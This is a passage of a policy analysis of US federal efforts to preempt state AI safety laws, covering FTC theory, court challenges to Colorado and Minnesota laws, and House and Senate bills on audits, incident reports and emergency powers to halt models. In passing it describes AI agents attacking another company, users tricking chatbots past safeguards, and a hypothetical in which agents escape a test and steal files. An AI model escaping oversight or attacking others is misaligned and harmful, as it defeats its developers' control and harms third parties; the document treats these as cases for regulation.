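The FCC would have trouble adopting an AI disclosure standard that displaces state law, because under *Mozilla v. FCC* the agency can't preempt state rules on a subject it has no power to regulate. The FTC has a better starting point because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices in nearly every industry, including AI.

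In July 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons (FTC, 2026). Under the proposal, a company deceives customers if it secretly steers an AI system toward an objective other than the ones they give it, because they expect the system to pursue theirs. A state law that requires such steering would therefore conflict with Section 5 and be "impliedly preempted". Ordinary mistakes by a model wouldn't count as deception. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers might violate Section 5.

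Suppose an employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool's developer fears liability under a state discrimination law, so it adjusts the rankings to narrow the gap between two groups. If the employer thinks the rankings are unadjusted, the FTC could call the adjustment deceptive, and the developer could not use the state law as a defense.

The developer can obey both laws simply by telling the employer about the adjustment. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that states will probably argue this, since transparency, risk-management and antidiscrimination rules can coexist with truthful disclosure. The FTC could answer that state law still obstructs federal policy by pushing developers into changes that are hard to explain fully to users. But that is a very broad reading of Section 5. States have had their own consumer protection laws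 alongside it for decades, and the FTC concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law.

Deciding what counts as a "truthful output" is also difficult. A chatbot can give the wrong date for a battle, but the accuracy of a ranking of job applicants depends on what the employer wants to measure. If past managers underrated women, a model trained on their evaluations may become more accurate when a developer corrects for that. In other cases, a correction could make the model's predictions worse. Under the FTC's theory, a court would have to tell these cases apart.

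Under *Loper Bright*, courts would not have to accept the FTC's reading of Section 5. EFF (2026), a comment from digital-rights groups, argues that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws when Congress has not done so. It adds that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI outputs are accurate enough. This objection is awkward for an administration that accuses Colorado of interfering with speech. If the First Amendment protects a model's answers from a state's views on fairness, it presumably also protects them from a federal agency's views on ideology.

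No final version of the statement is known. Even if the FTC adopted it unchanged and courts accepted the theory, a state's 15-day accident-reporting rule would survive, because a developer can send that report without changing anything its model tells users.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment gives opponents of state AI laws two arguments. One concerns laws that affect what a model produces. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which challenged Colorado's 2024 law, argues that the state would force the company to change its chatbot Grok's answers to match the state's views. The Supreme Court has protected the choices social media companies make when they select and arrange posts, and xAI wants similar protection for its choices in training a model.

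Colorado could reply that it was regulating decisions about jobs, loans and housing, since the 2024 law applied when someone used a system's output as a basis for a consequential decision. An employer can't avoid discrimination law by claiming that a rejection letter is speech. This argument is strong for a tool that scores loan applicants, but weaker for a general chatbot, whose developer might change every answer to avoid liability for a few uses.

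The other argument concerns disclosure. Courts usually let governments require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts about their products, but are more suspicious when a company has to express an opinion on a disputed subject. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that having to publish a safety framework similarly forces it to take a position on whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

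California can answer that each developer chooses its own thresholds and writes its own framework. Incident reports are even easier to defend because they mostly state facts and go to officials in confidence. A court might therefore strike down the duty to publish a framework but leave the duty to report incidents in place.

xAI has already failed to get a quick ruling against one California disclosure law. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block a requirement that developers disclose information about their training data, because the company had not shown that the law would reveal trade secrets, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025).

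### Pigs, models and interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred from this a rule called the dormant Commerce Clause, under which states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. The order relies on this rule in its objection that some states regulate beyond their borders.

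The main obstacle is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. California imports almost all its pork, so the law mostly affected farmers elsewhere, and the producers said separating California's pork from everyone else's would be expensive. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected their claim that a state law is nearly always invalid if it has the practical effect of controlling business in other states. It also voted five to four to reject their claim that the burden on commerce clearly outweighed the benefits to California.

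State AI safety laws closely resemble the pork law in that they cover developers whose models reach the state's residents and treat local and outside companies alike. Many of the largest developers are based in California, so SB 53 does little to protect the state's companies from outside competition.

The government's strongest argument relies on the part of *Ross* that split the justices. Six of them kept some version of the test that weighs burdens against benefits, and five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One state's rule about a model's behavior may in effect govern the model everywhere, and fifty such rules could conflict. But this argument works better against laws that require developers to change a model than against laws that require them to file a report, because a developer can file a report in one state without affecting users in the others.

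xAI also argued that Colorado's law followed Colorado residents wherever they went. An out-of-state company using an AI system might have to comply because a single applicant lived in Denver, even if every part of the transaction happened elsewhere. That is a better objection than complaining about the law's indirect effects, since *Ross* did not approve laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. It is weaker in xAI's own case. The company stressed that it had no offices in Colorado, but conceded that it had business customers and many registered users there.

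### The Colorado case

On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado Attorney General Philip Weiser in federal court in Denver over the state's 2024 AI law, which was due to take effect on June 30. The law required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Besides making speech and commerce claims, xAI argued that the law was too vague and violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

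The equal protection claim concerned an exception in Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which covered unlawful differences in treatment or impact but left out uses of AI meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". On April 24, the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. It was the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In its announcement, the department argued that Colorado was making companies correct even unintentional disparities between racial or other groups while permitting discrimination that promoted diversity.

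The department may have chosen its claim for a procedural reason. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general intervene in equal protection cases about race, sex and a few other characteristics after certifying that the case is important to the public. No similar statute gives the department a special right to join every speech or commerce case. According to Gibson (2026), Colorado did not oppose the intervention in *xAI v. Weiser*, and the court allowed it the same day.

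Colorado could have replied that permitting a diversity program is different from requiring one, and that a court could strike out the exception and leave the rest, but it never had to. On the day the department intervened, Weiser joined xAI in asking the court to pause the case while legislators rewrote the law. Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) quotes their motion, in which they said that Weiser did not intend to enforce the law or any replacement until he had finished writing the rules to implement it.

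The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued on April 27, bars Weiser from investigating or punishing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to make that request. The order covers the 2024 law and any replacement passed in the same legislative session. Its protection is not limited to xAI, so companies that never sued also benefit.

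On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, says the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide on them. The FTC still objected in July because it thought the new law might make developers liable for discrimination by their customers.

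The state published revised draft rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the case was still open and enforcement still suspended in October. The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. No ruling on any of the constitutional claims is known, so the case hasn't tested the administration's theories.

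Local politics, rather than federal pressure, explains most of Colorado's retreat. Polis expressed reservations when he signed the original law in May 2024, and within weeks he, Weiser and the law's sponsor promised to revise it. In 2025 they asked for a delay, Weiser called the law "really problematic", and legislators postponed it to June 2026. Polis had also publicly supported the proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, while Weiser opposed it.

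xAI's complaint pointed out that nobody had introduced a bill to amend the law by April 9, and five weeks later Polis signed one. That timing suggests the lawsuit may have helped, but the session was about to end and the old law was about to take effect. A working group convened by Polis had already published a draft replacement in March. The lawsuit's clearer effect was the enforcement pause, and even that matched Weiser's plan to wait for the rules.

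### A federal filing that did not help in Minnesota

Minnesota banned AI "nudification" tools, which make realistic nude images of real people, from August 1, 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI challenged the ban in late July as a restriction on speech. The Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting the company, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a statement lets the federal government give its views without becoming a party. The filing shows that the order's child-safety exemption does little to restrain the department, since these tools can make images of children as well as adults.

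AI Challenge Watch's case tracker *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that on September 4 the court refused to block the ban. xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The company appealed. The ruling leaves the First Amendment question open, but it shows that a company with federal support must still meet the ordinary requirements for an injunction.

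### What happened in state legislatures

Federal pressure had its clearest success in Utah. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, sponsored a bill that would have made frontier developers publish plans for public safety and child protection. The White House told Utah's Senate leadership that it opposed the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill died when the session ended in March. Legislators may have had other reasons to drop it. But federal influence is more plausible here than in Colorado, because the White House objected to this bill while legislators were considering it.

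The effect of federal pressure is harder to judge in Florida. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, wanted state protections for AI users, and the state Senate passed a bill, but the House did not take it up in the regular session. House leaders preferred to leave AI to the federal government, as Trump wanted. They had also been fighting DeSantis over other matters for more than a year, and might not have taken up the bill even if there had been no federal order.

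Nebraska legislators also stalled or amended AI proposals in 2026. The state's session in even-numbered years lasts only 60 working days, and most bills fail, so a stalled bill there is weak evidence of federal pressure.

Missouri legislators worried that an AI law could endanger about $900 million in broadband funds. If they thought there was a one-in-ten chance that Commerce would put a bill on its list and successfully withhold all the money, passing the bill would carry an expected loss of $90 million, and most AI bills bring a state no revenue to offset the loss. The threat can work even if the funding condition is illegal, because the state would have to wait for a court to say so. Without a published list, legislators also can't tell which bills are safe.

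Other states passed AI laws despite the federal pressure. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month as Trump's order, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Minnesota passed its nudification ban. Mills reports that in October Connecticut began requiring employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether AI was involved, and that California enacted another AI law, SB 813. Even Colorado passed a chatbot safety law in the same session that it weakened its discrimination law.

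Republicans control the legislatures in Utah, Florida and Missouri and hold most seats in Nebraska's legislature, which is officially nonpartisan. New York, Illinois, California and Connecticut have Democratic governors and legislatures. The order therefore seems to work mainly through party loyalty and the fear of losing money, which gives it little influence over the states that have gone furthest on AI safety. A handful of bills isn't enough to prove this, since Democratic states were already more likely to regulate technology companies.

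State attorneys general can also act without new AI laws. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, eight of them filed coordinated lawsuits on October 14 accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. They relied on general state laws against unfair and deceptive practices. The administration would have difficulty attacking those laws as AI regulation, because they apply to every business and closely resemble the federal statute that the FTC enforces.

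### What a company gains while the law is uncertain

A company can profit from a challenge to a state law even if the state eventually wins. Suppose compliance would cost the company $6 million a year and a lawsuit suspends enforcement for one year. The company saves up to $6 million. If there is also a 30% chance that legislators use that year to write a lighter law costing the company $2 million a year, the delay saves it another $1.2 million on average in every later year. Colorado's legislature replaced its law during the pause, though the pause may not have been its main reason.

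The saving depends on whether the state can punish violations committed in the meantime. Colorado's agreement removes the usual risk of penalties for them. If the state adopted its final rules on December 15, 2026, xAI would have until January 12, 2027 to ask for an injunction. If the court refused on April 12, the attorney general could punish only violations after April 26. The law would have been in force for almost four months, but under the order the state could not punish a company for ignoring it during that time.

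Companies operating in Minnesota had neither a court order blocking enforcement nor an official's promise not to enforce the law. A company that kept offering a banned tool there while xAI appealed would risk $500,000 per violation. Uncertainty about whether a law is constitutional therefore protects a company much less than either would.

An informal promise about enforcement protects businesses less than an order does. Colorado's attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the promise doesn't bind future decisions and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the release of the final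 rules and the date the first duties take effect.

That request also shows that uncertainty doesn't help every company. A cautious developer may pay to comply with a state law that a court later strikes down, while a competitor that waits pays nothing. If the FTC adopts its statement, the cautious developer may also worry that federal officials will see the changes it made to satisfy a state as deceptive. Such companies have a good reason to want Congress to settle the question, even if some of them would accept stricter duties than the administration wants.

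## Federal bills and what they would do to each safety duty

Members of Congress have been proposing to preempt state AI laws since the spring of 2025. Their first proposals would have put nothing in place of the state laws. Since June 2026, the main proposals would combine preemption with federal safety duties, some of which are stricter than any in California, New York or Illinois. None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026.

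### Early attempts at preemption without federal duties

The House passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. Republican leaders chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of its 100 votes to end debate. Budget bills must concern federal money, so senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband grants. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions, then abandoned it and proposed removing the whole provision. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on July 1.

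That count overstates the opposition to preemption. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once the compromise had failed. At the time, no governor had signed any of the three state AI safety laws. The moratorium would have kept those laws from taking effect for ten years.

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that Republicans were circulating new language to block the enforcement of state AI laws. President Trump wanted it in the annual defense bill, which few members like to vote against. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise gave up on that plan in early December, after members of both parties objected, and Trump signed his order on state AI laws about a week later.

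The White House published recommendations for Congress on March 20, 2026, calling for a national policy that would displace burdensome state AI laws. They included no bill text, so nobody can compare them with state law duty by duty.

The bargain on offer changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, in April. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate afterward, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks. In early June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The same week, a bipartisan group in the House released a draft bill with mandatory duties.

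### The June draft: three years of preemption in exchange for audits

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their discussion draft on June 4 with two more members from each party. The draft is 269 pages long, and much of it covers subjects such as job training and research, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* calls the frontier model rules the most important part for many companies.

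The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would stop states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. A Q&A from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize". Roll Call reports that the draft would also displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking. State laws on how people use AI would survive, as would general laws and the common law.

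Many of the federal duties copy SB 53. A large developer would publish a safety framework, and any covered developer would publish a report with each new model and report incidents within 15 days. The draft goes further than the states in several places, including its definition of an incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control would both count, whether or not anyone is hurt. Under the draft, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not require.

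The draft also counts any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as an incident, which is too broad. Every time a user tricks a chatbot into answering a forbidden question, one of its safeguards has failed. Read literally, the clause could overwhelm officials with trivial reports.

Large developers would also have to hire a licensed auditor twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would license the auditors. Trahan's office puts the center's current budget at $15 million, and the draft would authorize $100 million a year. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer follows its framework, but the federal auditors would also judge whether the framework is good enough.

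Auditors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an auditor expects a model to produce $40 billion in benefits and fears a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. If the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 200, the expected loss is $50 billion and it fails. No auditor today can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened. An auditor could recommend corrections, but the draft has no penalty for ignoring them. Its penalties cover failures to hire an auditor, give it access, file reports and keep records.

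The whistleblower section is the strongest part of the draft. Unlike the California and Illinois laws, it would protect any current or former employee or contractor who reports a violation of federal law on AI. A worker who lost a job in retaliation could get it back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. But the section covers reports of violations, so it might not protect an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no federal rule.

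The draft would also raise penalties, fining any covered developer, large or not, up to $1 million per violation and counting each day as a new violation. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue under the federal law. But if the federal attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would pause until the federal one ended. A company facing an aggressive state attorney general might therefore welcome a slow federal lawsuit.

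Other changes would reduce what officials and the public learn. California and New York require summaries of internal risks, but these would become optional because the draft would create a confidential channel for them without requiring anyone to use it. Illinois will make developers publish their audits, whereas the federal audits would go to CAISI and be exempt from public-records requests. Another clause would bar any government from regulating a company with information the company gave CAISI under CAISI's listed duties, which include reviewing audits. Developers could cite that clause to resist new rules based on what auditors found.

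### The FRONTIER Act: narrower preemption and a power to stop models

In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft with a formal bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill drops the draft's chapters on jobs and research. It would displace state requirements on only three subjects: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. It expressly spares state laws that protect minors. Its preemption is narrower than the draft's but no longer expires after three years.

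The bill repairs several weaknesses in the June draft. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, as in New York and Illinois, and the bill drops the clause about failed safeguards. Developers would have to provide summaries of internal risks, normally every three months, and publish their audits with redactions. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas the three states let developers write them largely as they like. But the bill no longer requires a framework to cover how the developer manages the risks of using a model internally.

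The whistleblower section disappeared as well. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the omission odd because the bill creates a confidential channel for any employee to report an incident, but "they just can't keep their job afterward". This slightly overstates the problem. The bill's three preempted subjects do not obviously include retaliation against employees, so the California and Illinois protections would probably survive, and several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California. An engineer in Texas or Washington would have no equivalent protection.

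Each bill also draws the line between large and small developers differently. The June draft exempts any company with revenue of $50 million or less in the previous year. The FRONTIER Act looks at the past 36 months. A "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, while a "very large" one must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The invented companies below have all trained a model above the computing threshold:

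| Developer | Revenue | AI spending over three years | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | $10 million a year | $3 billion | Frontier developer | Exempt | Frontier developer |
| Gorse | $30 million a year | $3 billion | Frontier developer | Exempt | Large |
| Hawthorn | $4 billion last year, $8 billion over three years | $15 billion | Large | Large | Very large |
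| Ivy | $700 million a year | $800 million | Large | Large | Frontier developer |

The FRONTIER Act treats Gorse as large because of its spending, despite its small sales. Fir still avoids the heavier duties because the bill requires both spending and revenue. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so if dangerous models became cheaper to train, Congress would have to pass a new act to cover developers who fell below the thresholds.

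Both bills also define an affiliate as a company that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this would exclude a parent company that owns a developer directly. The state laws count the revenue of direct owners too. A court would probably treat the federal wording as a drafting error, but Congress could fix it with a few words.

The most important addition is an emergency power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this broadly, as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. A secretary who wanted to use the power often could argue that many frontier models already qualify.

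Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Hawthorn on May 3. Hawthorn has until May 13 to request a hearing. If it waits until the last day, the Secretary must decide by June 12, and the order lapses on June 17 unless a final order replaces it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making new findings. Hawthorn could challenge the final order in federal court in Washington, but until then a court could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The model could therefore be offline for more than six weeks before a judge considered whether it was dangerous. Violating the order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

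An emergency order would also cover models that Hawthorn later trained on the banned model's outputs, which would close the distillation gap in the state laws, but only for these orders. It would be less effective against published weights, because it binds only Hawthorn, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A stranger who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

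The FRONTIER Act would make this procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That could conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), that bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to act. If Congress passed both bills, Homeland Security could lose that power wherever the risk was imminent, unless Congress expressly tied the power to the FRONTIER Act's procedure.

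### The Senate's duty of care

By September 2026, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The senators had published no text, so the bill's terms could easily have changed.

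The draft would impose a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take precautions against harming others. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. None of the three state laws imposes such a duty. Under the duty, officials could argue that a developer's framework was too weak, even if the developer had followed it fully.

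Under the draft, the government could also block the release of models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not agreed how strong this power should be or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. The draft would override state AI laws, but the reported terms do not show which ones.

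The table compares the three serious proposals with the state laws, including the parts of the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in 2027 and 2028. It follows the sponsors' view of which state duties their bills would displace.

| Duty | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Kept, after a gap of up to a year | Kept, after the same gap, with federal minimum requirements added | Not reported |
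| Incident report | Kept with a wider definition; deadline weakened from New York's and Illinois's 72 hours to 15 days | Kept with a wider definition and a 72-hour deadline | Not reported |
| Whistleblower protection | Added for all workers, but only for reports of federal violations | State protections probably kept; nothing added | Not reported |
| Audit | Added nationwide; Illinois's public report removed | Added nationwide, with public reports | Testing likely, but by whom is disputed |
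| Duty of care | Not added | Not added | Added |
| Power to stop a release | Not added | Added for imminent catastrophic risk | Added |
| Penalties | Increased to $1 million a day | Increased to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not reported |
| Private lawsuits | Mostly kept against developers; largely removed against auditors | Mostly kept against developers; largely removed against auditors | Not reported |

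The last row needs some explanation. None of the three state laws creates a general right for injured people to sue developers, but people can sue under ordinary state law, for example for negligence. Both House bills leave general state laws in place but give licensed auditors near-complete immunity if a catastrophe follows. Victims could hold an auditor liable only for a death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. Few firms might risk auditing a frontier developer without that immunity, but it also gives careless auditors much less to fear from lawsuits by victims.

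### One developer under each version of the law

Hawthorn, the largest of the invented companies, has its headquarters in San Francisco. It sells one frontier model and uses a stronger one internally. Suppose Congress passes one of these bills on March 1, 2027. On April 10, agents running on the internal model escape a test and steal files from another company, but nobody is injured.

Without a federal law, Hawthorn would keep following the three state laws, but it probably would not have to report the April escape to any of those states.

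Under the June draft, Hawthorn could stop following the state rules on March 1, because the preemption clause has no delayed start. Its first federal framework and audit would be due on March 1, 2028. The April escape would count as a federal incident, but CAISI would have until August 28 to open the reporting channel, so Hawthorn might have nowhere to report it on time. The preemption clause and the federal duties would both expire on March 1, 2030, so Hawthorn would have three years without state rules and about two years of federal frameworks and audits. Only the whistleblower protection would continue, though there would be fewer federal AI rules whose violations people could report.

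The FRONTIER Act leaves a similar gap at the start. Once the reporting channel opened, Hawthorn would have 72 hours to report an escape like the one in April. As a very large developer, it would need an annual compliance audit and a deeper assessment at least every six months. The assessments would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed an organization able to do them. The bill sets no date for that first license, so the assessments might never start if the industry produced no qualified assessor. But from the first day, the Secretary could order Hawthorn to stop using the internal model.

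Under the Senate draft, Hawthorn would have to show that it had designed its models to prevent catastrophes, and the April escape would be evidence against it. The government could refuse to let it release the stronger model. Stan describes this power as applying to releases, so Hawthorn might be able to keep using the model internally while it argued with the government. The FRONTIER Act could therefore be stricter than the Senate draft for a company that has not released its most dangerous model.

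If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act's duties as a federal floor, states could keep stricter laws. Hawthorn would still owe California its framework and New York its 72-hour reports on March 1, so the gap at the start would disappear. But Hawthorn would also have to deal with several governments. If preparing the extra state documents cost $2 million per state each year, three states would cost $6 million, or 0.15% of last year's revenue, and thirty states with similar rules would cost $60 million. Thirty states that demanded different changes to the model would be a much heavier burden, which is the best argument for a federal ceiling on at least some subjects.

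The daily penalties could matter more to Hawthorn than the paperwork. Suppose Hawthorn is 20 days late reporting an incident that injures people and is reportable under every law. If each of the three states treats the delay as a single first violation, Hawthorn would owe them at most $3 million in total, while either House bill would allow penalties of up to $20 million.

### Where companies and their critics stand

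OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits. Under it, the government would test models beforehand but could not block their release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on testing methods "that do not yet exist". The auditors in both House bills would face the same problem. OpenAI has also suggested building a national standard from rules that states adopt first.

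The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some industry groups opposed the June draft, as did civil society and labor groups. Companies that wanted the 2025 moratorium would give up a great deal under the draft, which combined temporary preemption with permanent whistleblower rights and audits twice a year. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored both House bills, argues for the revised version in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, saying he prefers its uniform standards to fifty sets of state rules.

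Safety groups mostly like the federal duties and dislike the preemption. Bullock calls the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good because its preemption is so sweeping. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the draft would turn the present floor into a federal ceiling and called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attention to catastrophic risk but thought the draft offered too little to justify overriding the states, citing their laws on child safety and consumer protection. Much of that law would survive, because the draft does not preempt rules on how companies offer AI or how people use it. The objection is stronger for laws on how developers build and test models.

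The revised bill won some critics over. Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press releases, quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, calling it "the strongest ai safety proposal to date". ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the preemption and the lack of whistleblower protection. In a separate statement of principles, ARI accepts narrow preemption on certain conditions. It wants the government to check models itself at first, because no independent auditing market exists yet, and to keep the power to act when private auditors fail. The FRONTIER Act meets the condition on power to act better than the one on government checks, since its emergency orders do not depend on auditors but its regular assessments do.

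*Congress moves at tech pace* also warns that the bill would displace named state laws even though its own rules might not survive in court. Developers could use the compelled-speech argument against a federal disclosure duty as easily as against a state one. If a court struck down the federal duty on narrower grounds, such as a flaw in how the Commerce Department wrote its rules, but left the preemption clause in place, states still could not impose their own. Congress could avoid this by providing that state duties take effect again whenever a court suspends the federal ones.

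State officials of both parties opposed the 2025 moratorium. Forty attorneys general signed a letter against it in May, and 17 Republican governors followed in June. They objected to losing protections that Congress was not offering to replace. The House bills partly address this objection by letting state attorneys general receive federal reports and sue, but officials could enforce only the duties Congress wrote.

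Labor has less to gain from these bills than safety groups do. The June draft's workforce chapter provides for job forecasts, surveys and AI training for teachers. It would change the disclosures in mass-layoff notices, but it offers only a study of a possible program to help displaced workers. The FRONTIER Act contains nothing on workers. Both bills would mostly leave state rules on AI in hiring and management in place, because those rules regulate the use of AI.

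Both sides have spent heavily. Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns for a single national AI policy, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Carson and a former Republican congressman started a rival network, Public First, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to its advocacy group. Shortly before the June draft appeared, ARI began an advertising campaign in Massachusetts that urged Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Seven weeks later, she and Obernolte introduced a bill with narrower preemption. The advertising may have contributed to that change, but Trahan and Obernolte had released the draft to collect objections, and many groups had raised the same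 objection as ARI.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee in July and that it was still there in September. The June draft never became a formal bill. In the Senate, Cruz canceled a committee session planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, and then said he might hold one in September. Congressional leaders could still attach preemption to another bill before January, as they tried to do in 2025, but the objections that defeated that attempt remain.

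After the election, Democrats will decide which AI bills get hearings and votes in the Senate, because Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee and Thune will no longer be majority leader. In the House, Trahan and Peters will be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the differences among state laws. They also mention that technology shares fell by $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote. The fall shows that investors were worried, though not necessarily about AI safety rules.

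Democrats will still need Republican votes, because most bills require 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump has repeatedly asked for preemption, so he may reject a federal floor that leaves every state law in place. Democrats can refuse preemption unless it comes with strong federal duties. The obvious compromise is close to the FRONTIER Act, perhaps with the whistleblower section restored and preemption that expires. Trahan and Peters have shown that some Democrats will accept preemption on such terms.

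If the two parties can't agree, the state laws stay. That gives Democrats a better bargaining position than they had in 2025, when few state duties existed and the moratorium would have blocked them before they took effect. From January 1, 2027, large developers will have to comply with the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and each further state that passes a law will make a federal deal more valuable to those developers.

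## How the wording of a preemption clause changes what firms do

Any federal deal would have to specify which state laws it displaces, and companies would plan around that wording. A broad preemption clause can remove state duties that no federal duty replaces. A vague one lets a company argue for whichever reading it prefers while the courts decide. The two House bills, the June draft and the FRONTIER Act, each have some of these problems, and a few wording changes would fix most of them.

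### One chatbot rule with two labels

Suppose a state bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to residents until they have tested whether it encourages self-harm and fixed any problems they find. Congress then passes the June draft, which displaces state laws on how companies develop AI models. The draft spares laws on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations for 3 Years*.

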